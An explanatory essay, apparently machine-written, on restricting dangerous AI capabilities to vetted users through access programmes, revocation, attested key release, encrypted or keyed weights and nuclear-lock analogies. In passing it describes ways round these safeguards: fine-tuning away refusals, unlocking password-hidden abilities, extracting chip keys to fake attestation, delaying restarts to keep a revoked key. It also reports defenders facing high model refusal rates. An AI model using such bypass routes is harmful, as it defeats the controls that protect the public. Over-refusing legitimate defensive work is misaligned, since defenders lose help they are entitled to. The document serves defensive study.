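# Tying dangerous AI capabilities to authorised users, and disabling them when custody is lost

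## What it means to tie a dangerous capability to its authorised users

Some abilities of AI models, such as writing code that breaks into computers or advanced practical knowledge of biological viruses, are useful to defenders and scientists but dangerous in other hands. A company with such a model can offer the ability to everyone or to nobody. It can also try to make the ability work only for people and machines it has approved, and to switch it off when an account, key, chip or copy of the model leaves authorised control. Most of the tools for this come from older fields, especially computer security and weapons control.

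In December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-55182. A hospital's security team that has patched its servers might ask a model for a working exploit, code that breaks in through the flaw, to check the patch on a test machine. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reproduces the answers to a similar request. For an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 declined and offered harmless substitutes such as a version scanner. For an account in OpenAI's scheme for vetted defenders, it wrote the exploit, a vulnerable test server and instructions. When the next prompt called for running the exploit on a live address, GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted account, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group, broke into a test service. OpenAI trained this variant mainly to be more permissive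 and did not intend a significant gain in skill, so the levels of access differ mainly in what the model is allowed to do for the user.

Now suppose a thief steals the hospital's password, logs in and types the same sentence. The hospital should get its exploit and the thief should get nothing, even though their requests are identical. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives a biological example, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system need the answer, and the wording of the question cannot reveal which of them is asking.

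### The basic terms

A member of the hospital's team logs in with a *credential*, which is anything that proves identity or permission, such as a password or a hardware security key. The key is a small device that signs a challenge with a secret nobody can copy out of it. Programs have credentials too, usually an *API key*, a secret string that lets software use a model on an account's behalf. *Authentication* is the check that someone is who they say they are. *Authorisation* is the decision about what an authenticated person, organisation or machine may do. The thief with the password passes authentication and can then do whatever the hospital was authorised to do.

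An account's *capability profile* is the set of capabilities open to that user or deployment. A *trusted-access programme* gives vetted users capabilities that others do not get, or refuses their requests less often. Such programmes often rely on a *classifier*, a separate model that labels requests or answers so that the provider can block or reroute the risky ones.

*Custody* is physical or administrative control over something, such as a weapon, chip, account or credential. *Revocation* means withdrawing a permission. In the example, the hospital has lost custody of its password. The remedy is revocation, but someone must first notice the loss.

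*Model weights* are the numbers set during a model's training, and whoever holds a usable copy can run the model. Most users never handle the weights and instead use a *cloud-served model*, which runs on the provider's or a partner's computers and answers over a network. *Attestation* is a signed statement that others can check, made by a device about what it is or what software it runs.

Standards bodies define some of these terms differently. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's rules for logging in to government services, uses "authenticator" for the password or device and "credential" for the record that ties that authenticator to an identity.

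### Three places for a lock

The most familiar way to tie a capability to authorised users is through their accounts. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a set of proposals for giving cyber defenders a head start, describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer blocks requests for exploits from most users but allows them from authorised researchers, with identity checks and heavier logging. Custody is split, so a user such as a hospital must protect its credentials, and the provider must protect the weights, the list of approved accounts and the classifier that filters requests. The arrangement fails if the provider loses control of the weights, because anyone running a copy in another data centre can skip the account check.

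Developers can also restrict access to a dangerous capability through the model itself. They can leave the dangerous knowledge out of the version that ordinary users get. Wybitul rates this as robust, because no prompt can extract knowledge the model lacks, but impractical, because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. Developers can also give users encrypted weights that are unusable without a key. In both cases, the user may hold a model file, but the developer must keep custody of the fuller version or the key.

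Training a model to refuse is much weaker protection than tying a capability to authorised users, at least against someone who has the model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects the experiments on this weakness. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. That model is old, but the weakness is general because anyone who can run a model's weights can usually train them further.

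The third place is the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one computer can establish the state of another. The device produces signed evidence about its hardware and software. A verifier appraises that evidence against a policy and passes the result to a third party with something to protect, which decides how to act on it. One use case is a machine-learning model on a device that a customer has bought. The manufacturer releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after the device passes the appraisal. The people the manufacturer wants to keep out may include the customer, so the secret that signs the evidence has to stay out of the customer's reach even though the customer has custody of the machine.

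Designers can combine these locks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hold time-limited credentials with a narrow scope, which the agent cannot pass on. Cloud platforms would tie each credential to a trusted environment, so that a stolen one would not work anywhere else. At the hospital, a thief could not then use a stolen credential on their own laptop, but a thief who had broken into the hospital's approved machine would still pass both checks.

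### Two ways to be wrong

An access control can fail by admitting an unauthorised user or by shutting out an authorised one. Temoshok and colleagues ask organisations to weigh both the harm if a false claimant takes over an account and the harm if the identity system fails to recognise the correct person. Wybitul calls the equivalent errors in a model's answers under-refusals and over-refusals. Under-refusals are more harmful than they look individually, because an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones and collect the answers.

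The second error is common but easy to neglect, because a defender who gives up leaves no incident behind. In August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Others were not given access at all. When Anthropic gave an early group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, an executive at Baptist Health South Florida complained that healthcare appeared to be missing from the partner list, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. By September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) listed health systems among the defenders the company most wanted to reach.

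Restrictions on a capability itself tend to be blunt and to block good uses along with bad ones. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, an early statement of the problem by Anderljung and Hazell, calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". If the provider has only the text of a request, a stricter filter lets through fewer harmful requests but blocks more legitimate ones. Information from outside the text can reduce both kinds of error, which is the main reason to ask who the user is.

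The burden of verification on legitimate users depends on whether the model already answers their requests. Wybitul notes that offering verification leaves no legitimate user worse off if the model would otherwise have refused, but requiring it for answers that users can now get without it does add a burden. As an upper bound, Wybitul estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. That is an average over all users, and a virologist would need verification for most of a working day's queries. The burden would also vary between countries, because a scheme that accepts only certain biosafety certificates can exclude competent researchers who live where nobody issues them. Wybitul therefore wants manual approval as a stopgap.

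Sometimes the check cannot be completed because the network is down, the identity service does not respond, or the classifier's result is too uncertain to use. A control that *fails closed* then disables the capability, while one that *fails open* leaves it available. Failing closed keeps the thief out, but it also locks out the hospital's team if an attack has cut their connection when they need the tool. Failing open lets the team keep working, but it gives the thief a reason to break the check instead of trying to pass it. The better choice depends on which error would do more harm, and for how long.

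There are settings between full access and none. Wybitul would refuse sensitive requests from unverified users by default, but when the classifier is unsure, the system might generate the answer with extra logging and put it through a further safety review before the user sees it. Birkholz and colleagues allow for either reducing a machine's privileges or taking it out of service when it cannot prove its state. They also describe a watchdog timer that forces a device to restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results, so an attacker cannot prevent the restart by blocking those messages.

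### Cutting off a service, recalling a file

A provider can quickly revoke access to a cloud-served model because every answer is computed on machines that the provider or its partner controls. The provider can check the account before each answer and refuse the request. If the hospital reports the theft at noon, the provider can lock the thief out a minute later.

Cutting off a thief's access does not remove an exploit already saved on the thief's disk. An agent the thief started may also keep running after the login that started it has ended, unless the provider stops it too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks organisations to decide in advance whether the credentials of such agents expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation.

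A developer can't refuse to run a model for someone who has a copy of its weights, because the copy runs on any suitable hardware and need never contact the developer. Toh and Jain list what a developer can do with a hosted model, including monitoring its use, limiting the rate of requests, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model altogether, and note that the developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on models whose developers publish the weights, says there is "no undo button". The same is true of stolen weights, except that the developer may not know a copy exists. Encryption or a hardware lock can change this, but only if it was in place before the weights were copied.

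Cobalt Strike suggests how long it can take to curb the abuse of a tool once attackers have it. It is a commercial program, with no AI involved, that imitates intrusions so that companies can test their defences. Attackers have abused it since 2012. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reports that Microsoft, a healthcare security group and the program's owner made meaningful progress against the abuse only in 2023. They did this partly by seizing the internet domains that attackers were using, but nobody recalled the attackers' copies of the program.

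### What a valid credential leaves open

A successful login shows that someone possesses and controls the password or device tied to an account. Temoshok and colleagues define authentication this way, which is a weaker guarantee than people tend to assume. Requiring two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical device, makes theft harder. Requiring the user to press a button on the device guards against malware that logs in unseen from the owner's computer. Neither measure stops a colleague from borrowing the session or detects what the user intends to do, so a hospital administrator with a genuine key and a grudge would still pass both checks.

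*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals in biology, recommends verified access for scientists but lists several obstacles: shared credentials, spoofing, uneven oversight, and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. OpenAI similarly writes that, to widen access for cyber work responsibly, it needs more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A login can at best establish who is using the model.

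OpenAI has less direct sight of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when customers come through another company's platform, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. When a request is made with an API key, there may be no person at the keyboard. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues are some of the most careful rules on identity, but they do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access through APIs, which is how software uses these models.

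Providers therefore watch behaviour as well. If a hospital's account starts probing a bank, the provider should call the hospital, whatever credential the account presented. Wybitul sees ordinary identity checks, which cost under $2 per user, mainly as a deterrent and a trail for investigators. Both are weak against someone who has stolen the hospital's credential, since the trail leads to the hospital. The checks also put honest users' privacy at risk, because a provider that links real names to sensitive questions creates a record that others may want to read or steal.

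### Four questions for any such control

Four questions distinguish one control from another, and they apply equally well to a nuclear weapon with a coded lock and to a chat account.

An access control may check a person, an organisation, a secret, a device or the content of a request. The thief gets in because the account check tests whether the user has a secret, and the hospital mistakes this for a check of who the user is.

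Several parties may be able to turn off the capability, but the one that wants it off can't always do so itself. The hospital can close an employee's login, the provider can suspend the hospital, and a cloud partner may be able to stop the service for both.

When custody is lost, somebody has to notice, report it and reach whoever can disable the capability. Until then, the thief still counts as an authorised user. The outcome also depends on whether the lock fails open (leaving the capability usable) or closed (disabling it) in the meantime, and on whether the missing item is a password, which the provider can cancel, or a file, which it cannot.

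Tying a dangerous capability to its authorised users does not protect against answers the model has already given, misuse by insiders, or other models with the same skill. The chief information security officer of Corewell Health, a Michigan hospital group, told Becker's Hospital Review that the group's planning assumes hacking abilities like those of Mythos will become broadly accessible, and that it is preparing to withstand and recover from the attacks.

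## Permissive action links on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s for weapons it kept at allied bases in Europe, where the soldiers and pilots closest to a bomb often served another government. Writers on AI governance cite PALs as a precedent because the lock lets one party hold a weapon while another decides whether it can be armed.

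### Token custody

In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured American weapon sites in Europe with Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, retells what Agnew remembered decades later. At one airbase, German fighter-bombers were armed with American nuclear weapons, and the German pilots had virtual control over them. Agnew asked the young American guarding the planes what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

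That American soldier's presence had a legal purpose, because it let the government say that it had not transferred the bomb to an ally. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*, General Maxwell Taylor explained that the executive branch accepted Congress's view that the president could not legally transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses.

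The committee did not believe this. Its delegation had visited more than fifteen sites in eight countries, and in February 1961 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned President Kennedy of unauthorised use under a "fictional" custody system. The chairman, Chet Holifield, raised the problem in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) with General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe. Holifield called the arrangement "just a token custody" and pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act did not define "custody". He feared spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which part of an allied army would seize the weapons. He said Agnew had proposed an electronic device with a master control in American hands.

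Kennedy also doubted whether American control conformed to the law. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, he halted weapons shipments to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 he signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units.

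Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote a memo that was attached to the order. It is more careful about what a lock can do than much of the later writing on PALs. Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of increasing technical difficulty: stopping a single psychotic individual, satisfying the legal and political requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Existing safeguards already partly met the first aim. The equipment of 1962 could not fully meet the last, which Wiesner thought required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

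Wiesner also priced five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, with completion expected in August 1964. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the government's highest priority. But when two NATO members quarrelled in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller battlefield weapons still had no PAL. Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring control of nuclear weapons*, found that mechanical combination locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981.

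### Always and never

Part of the delay came from the armed forces, who had a serious objection. A coded lock helps prevent unauthorised detonation, but it adds one more thing that can go wrong when the president orders a weapon's use. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, reports that insiders call this requirement the "always/never rule". *Always/Never* announces a documentary named after the rule by Sandia National Laboratories, which developed many of the control devices.

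Lemnitzer put the military case to the committee, arguing that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war and that American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that kept the codes. A device introduced in a hurry could in effect disarm its owner. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough. As a concession to them, officials changed the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which sounded less restrictive.

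The committee that had prompted the effort to add locks agreed with Lemnitzer about some weapons. It wanted locks on weapons that foreigners could reach but saw no need for them aboard American ships, where they might only cause delay.

Wiesner answered that the codes could be held at any level of command. If the situation became desperate, Washington could release them to the American custodians in the field, and readiness would return to what it had been before the locks. He added that any system of control already had to deliver an order to fire, and a code could travel by the same route. This argument is good as long as the route exists, but Holifield's group had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

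A PAL fails closed, meaning that the weapon stays locked without the code, and Lemnitzer feared that this would shut out authorised users. Wiesner's emergency release is a planned way to make the lock fail open. It makes the weapon as ready for use as it was before PALs, but preventing unauthorised use again depends on whoever is with the bomb.

The locks also helped the army keep nuclear weapons where it wanted them. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied PALs, explains in a long note, *The secret code is 00000000*, that NATO planned to stop a Soviet invasion near the West German border with small nuclear weapons. These had to be with forward units, which the invader might overrun within days, and a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission. Locks reduced both risks, so commanders could place the weapons far forward more safely.

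### The code and the sealed lock

Much about PALs is still secret, and their designs changed considerably over the decades. The Department of Defense defines a PAL in its handbook as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code or combination.

The crash programme of 1962 used two kinds of lock. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On bombs that engineers could not easily modify, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for a plug needed to arm the weapon. The plugs would stay in safes built to destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett got no lock at first because it was too compact and might be too close to the front.

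Codes grew from four digits to six and then twelve in later models. Some of these models accepted several codes, so a headquarters could unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked, or run an exercise with a training code that unlocked nothing. Crews could also change the codes on some models, which made a stolen code useless.

A short code is safe only if the lock limits the number of guesses. Someone who tries *k* different codes against an *n*-digit lock succeeds with probability *k*/10ⁿ. If a six-digit lock allowed five tries (an illustrative number), a guesser would have five chances in a million. With unlimited tries, the guesser would eventually get in. Later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

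The harder problem was stopping someone from bypassing the lock. According to Stein and Feaver, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on this from 1961. They looked for a design in which interfering with the lock would ruin the weapon, rather than trying to make the lock indestructible, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work. Designers placed the lock deep inside the weapon, and in later models either tampering or repeatedly entering false codes disables the weapon until it is rebuilt at the factory. Stein and Feaver report the belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code.

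The Pentagon is more cautious in public. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), part of a safety manual, says that PALs *delay* deliberate unauthorised use. Delay helps only if someone is trying to recover the weapon, and American security rules require forces to regain control of a lost weapon immediately.

Separate systems exist for disabling a weapon that its guards are about to lose. Command disablement lets a person trigger a mechanism that disables essential parts without an explosion. An active protection system detects an attempt to reach critical components and damages or destroys them without anyone present. Neither system is on every American weapon. The 1960 delegation had also wanted American vehicles at each site to evacuate warheads, along with independent means of destroying them.

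None of these devices identifies the person using it. A PAL checks only the code, so a rebel colonel who had learned it could unlock the weapon as easily as the American custodian. People do the other checks. Under the two-person rule, at least two screened and trained people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough to spot a wrong move by the other. Some of the combination locks also required two people, each of whom knew half the code. The codes that the president carries prove who is giving the order to use a weapon, but do not unlock any bomb. Under the 1996 manual, American custodians at a NATO base hand a weapon to an allied unit only after they have received valid orders through both the NATO and the American chain of command.

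### The eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear codes is that the code for America's Minuteman missiles was 00000000. It comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, the Pentagon denied that a code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

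Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force documents. Each underground launch centre had a panel with eight small wheels for an enabling code, and the missile manual in force in June 1973 listed their setting "under normal conditions" as 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch beside the wheels but none for entering a different number. Blair says that he and thousands of other crew members left the wheels at zero. The Air Force did not install panels that needed a code sent from outside with the launch order until 1977.

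The words "under normal conditions" leave a little room for the denial, since a launch is not a normal condition, but the missing checklist step makes that reading hard to sustain. An official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which Blair quotes, is more damaging. It says the change removed the enabling code from the launch centre so that one of the two officers could safely sleep on duty. Until then, the code did not restrain the officers, whatever its digits were, because it was in the same room as them.

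Bellovin raises a different objection, that the Minuteman code was never a PAL. The code controlled the missile's launch, whereas a PAL is part of the warhead and would still protect it if it were removed from the missile. This is right, so the zeros are not evidence that PALs on bombs in Europe had trivial codes. Bellovin seems to go too far in adding that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Kennedy's 1962 order covered American units as well as allied ones, and Wiesner's list of aims included preventing unauthorised use by "our own" forces.

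For the large missiles, which had no foreign soldiers near them, the armed forces had put ensuring that the weapons would always work when ordered ahead of ensuring that they would never be used without authorisation. Blair told Burr that American nuclear command generally favoured this priority for decades.

### What carries over to AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses several options for preventing dangerous training runs. One is a chip that works only when several parties have signed the instruction, and the paper compares this with PALs. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a more flexible version, in which chips need signatures from *N* out of *M* governors.

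A chip that needs signatures from several parties resembles the two-person procedures around a PAL more than the PAL itself. A PAL opens for anyone with the whole code, and in NATO the United States alone controlled the codes. The locks therefore gave host governments no veto, though the Italian government, for one, wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its soil. If a chip needs every party's signature, each party has a veto, which Sastry and colleagues recognise as a danger. Requiring only three of five signatures reduces that danger, because it then takes three refusals to block an action.

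Chips, like warheads, are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues base their case for controlling computing power on this, because a government can deny someone a chip far more easily than a trained model. The protective design of warheads also carries over to chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a processor that enforces rules on its use, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests chips that lock themselves when tampered with. The politics would still be difficult. Heim, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), thinks a remote off-switch could put off buyers even in allied countries. NATO members accept American locks on bombs because the bombs are American, whereas customers expect to own the chips they buy.

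The analogy is much weaker for model weights, because most of a PAL's strength depends on there being only one copy of the weapon it protects. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly warns that an international AI institution inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency would not automatically reproduce the conditions of the nuclear regime, partly because people can copy software.

A limit on wrong tries works in a warhead because the counter is sealed inside with everything the thief wants. It also works for a cloud-served model, where the provider can lock an account after a few bad passwords. It can't protect an encrypted file, because a thief can copy the file and test guesses on the copies, and no counter in the file can prevent this. A computer making a billion guesses a second would get through every twelve-digit number in about 17 minutes. Encrypted weights therefore need either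 a key far too long to guess or a separate piece of hardware that holds the key and counts wrong tries.

Disabling on loss is also less final for an AI model than for a warhead. Once guards wreck a warhead, nobody can use it again. A computer could erase its key when someone opens the case, but the capability survives if one readable copy of the weights exists elsewhere. A hosted model is easier to disable than a bomb, because the provider can block a stolen account without a device at the thief's end. Active protection, unlike an account cutoff, works even when every line of communication is down.

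Modern PALs are also harder to separate from the weapon than trained refusals are from a model. Bypassing a modern PAL leaves the thief with a broken weapon. Refusals are in the model's weights, but removing them, as in the Llama 2-Chat experiment, leaves a working model. In this respect they resemble the earliest PALs, which sat on the outside of the weapon's circuitry until designers recognised the weakness and moved them inward.

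Two-person codes transfer best to AI because they constrain people and depend little on what is being protected. A developer can require two employees to approve any export of the weights or any grant of a dangerous capability profile. But people can gradually stop following the rule. Blair writes that Minuteman crews slept on duty for years in violation of the two-person rule while the Air Force ignored the violations.

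The always/never standard is hard to transfer to AI because a warhead's lock may never have to open for real use, while a provider's access check runs all day. American rules allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident. A classifier with that error rate, which is far stricter than anyone requires, would still make about one mistake a day on a service with a million daily requests. A provider can tolerate this only because one wrong answer from a model rarely does harm on the scale of a detonation.

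Finally, a stolen warhead leaves an empty space where the next inspection will find it, and a copied file of weights does not.

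## Model weights that run only with a key or on approved hardware

If a developer encrypts a model's weights and keeps the key, a copy of the file is useless to anyone else. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit. This does not protect them while the model is running, because the computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and whoever administers the computer can normally read its memory. A hospital that received an encrypted model and its key could therefore save an unencrypted copy.

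Some customers still insist on running valuable models on machines they control, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). *Confidential computing* is meant to let them do this while keeping the weights secret. The hardware runs a program in a protected area that the machine's administrator cannot read. This usually protects a customer's data, but it can also protect a model from the customer. Anthropic gives the security of its weights as one of its two main reasons for working on confidential computing. Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's version to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

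### Attested key release

For a large model, the protected area covers both the main processor and the GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the processor runs a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-based computer isolated from the host, and encrypts that virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. The hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs.

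NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps for getting a model running in such a machine. In condensed form, with the hospital as the customer, they are:

1. The developer signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights and writes a policy on which machines and software may have the key. The parties also register reference values, the measurements that an approved machine should report.
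2. The hospital starts the software in a confidential virtual machine, with the GPU in its confidential mode.
3. The virtual machine asks a key server for the model's key and receives a *nonce*, a fresh random number.
4. The machine produces a signed report that contains the nonce and measurements of its processor, GPU, software and settings. A measurement is a short string calculated from the thing measured, and any alteration changes it.
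5. The key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the reference values and the policy. If they match, it sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

The report's reliability depends on its signature. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs sign their reports. Each GPU leaves the factory with a built-in identity key. When it boots, it creates an attestation key, signs that key with the identity key, and then signs its report with the attestation key. The verifier traces the signatures back to the identity key to confirm that the report came from a genuine NVIDIA chip. It then requests from NVIDIA the correct measurements for the driver and firmware listed in the report.

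The nonce stops anyone from recording a good report and replaying it from a different machine. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, adds a temporary key to the signed report. The key server encrypts its reply so that only this launch of this machine can open it.

"Protected memory" is a weaker protection on the GPU than on the CPU. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's main memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be far too slow. The chip still blocks unauthorised software from reading that memory.

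The scheme slows the model only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, with and without the protection. The protection reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts.

All of these checks concern the machine and its software, so the hospital still needs ordinary account controls in front of the model.

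### Refusing the next key

Suppose the developer disables the hospital's key on the server after learning that the hospital is reselling access. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, decryption should fail the next time the machine starts, and the service should not run. The system also fails closed if the key server is down, the GPU is in the wrong mode or a certificate has expired.

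Disabling the key doesn't stop a machine that already has it. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", so it doesn't slow down individual answers. If attestation happens only at startup, a running copy keeps working after the developer withdraws permission, until it restarts. The customer controls restarts, and a customer who expects to lose access has a good reason to avoid them.

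A lease would shorten this gap. The machine would get the key for a fixed period, say 24 hours, and then have to pass the check again to continue. The developer cannot reach into the protected area to take the key back, so the approved software must erase it when the lease runs out. The developer verified that software at startup, so it has some reason to trust the software to do this. The watchdog timer that Birkholz and colleagues describe would serve the same purpose by forcing a restart, after which the machine would need the key again.

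Designers of key-release systems know about the problem. The Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE lists software updates and expired authorisation among the events that a release decision must account for after the model has started.

Short leases make the customer more dependent on its connection to the developer. With a one-hour lease, a hospital that was cut off would lose the model within an hour.

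Routine repairs can lock the hospital out too. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, operators may relaunch a machine in an emergency, but this never gives them the key. If the repair changes a component that the report measures, the key server withholds the key until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement, so an urgent firmware patch on a Saturday could leave the hospital without its model until Monday.

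The customer can switch the model off faster than the developer can. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the operator can always cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the machine. With a cloud-served model, by contrast, the developer can stop the service at once.

### Who guards the machine

Attackers with physical access have defeated some protected-memory designs. NVIDIA says its system does not protect against physical attacks, side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use), or a dishonest administrator at the key server.

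*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers built these protected areas to resist software attackers, including one who controls the host's operating system. Someone else has to secure the building, which is why confidential computing products tend to be collaborations between chipmakers and cloud operators. This arrangement is reasonable for a cloud data centre, but when a customer runs the model on its own premises, the person with physical access to the hardware may be the one the developer wants to keep out.

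A key extracted from a genuine chip would be worse than one opened machine, because a thief could use it to make an ordinary computer look like an approved one and request the model. Under OPAQUE's standard, the verifier cannot distinguish a signature made with an extracted key from one made by the chip itself. The verifier rejects certificates that the manufacturer has revoked, but the manufacturer must first discover the theft.

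### A secret arrangement of the weights

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that hardware protection ends once a readable copy of the weights gets out. Several groups have therefore tried to build the protection into the weights themselves.

Developers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, but this protection is weak. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that training such a model on a few examples of the hidden ability makes it available again without the password.

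In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose *tiered language models*, which use a different kind of key. The developer publishes a single file that anyone can run as an ordinary public model. The key lists which parts of the network to swap with each other. An authorised user who makes these swaps gets a second model, which has the same weights in a different order and extra private capabilities. They mention advanced virology as something a developer might want to restrict this way.

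The swaps involve about 5% of the parameters. Some exchange attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on, between two layers. Others exchange individual neurons. The public model runs on the published weights, θ, and the private one on *C*ₖ(θ), where *C*ₖ is the rearrangement.

Swapping pieces of a finished model would break it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. In the first stage, both are trained on the same public text. The swappable 5% is updated using only the errors of the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% is updated using the errors of both. This training doesn't adjust the swappable part to suit the public model, so the public model comes to rely on the rest.

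In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the swappable part on private data, through the keyed arrangement. These parameters are still present in the public model, so changing them could disturb it. The training therefore minimises

*L* = *L*(private) + β*R*,

where *L*(private) is the keyed model's error on the private data, *R* measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were, and β sets how heavily the drift counts.

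El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The larger is less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 2-Chat 70B, and they could not test truly dangerous abilities in models this small, so they used three substitutes:

- They trained the larger model on 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of Spanish. The keyed arrangement steadily improved at Spanish and the public one did not, while both kept their English.
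- They taught the larger model to follow instructions. The keyed arrangement's win rate on a standard test rose from about 50% to above 85%, and the public one's fell to about 15%.
- They had the smaller model memorise 400 invented biographies. The keyed arrangement recalled all of them and the public one recalled none.

They also built a version with three keys for German, Turkish and Spanish, in which each higher key also unlocked everything the lower keys did. A developer could use this to give users different capabilities from the same file.

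Training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step adds only about 5% to the training compute and works nearly as well as training it at every step, which would double the compute. The public model also needs about 6% more steps to match an ordinary one.

### How well the arrangement resists attack

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks, all on the model that had memorised the biographies. In the first, an attacker without the key trains the public model on half of the biographies to try to recover the other half. This failed even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any of the biographies did just as well, so the hidden knowledge did not help the attacker.

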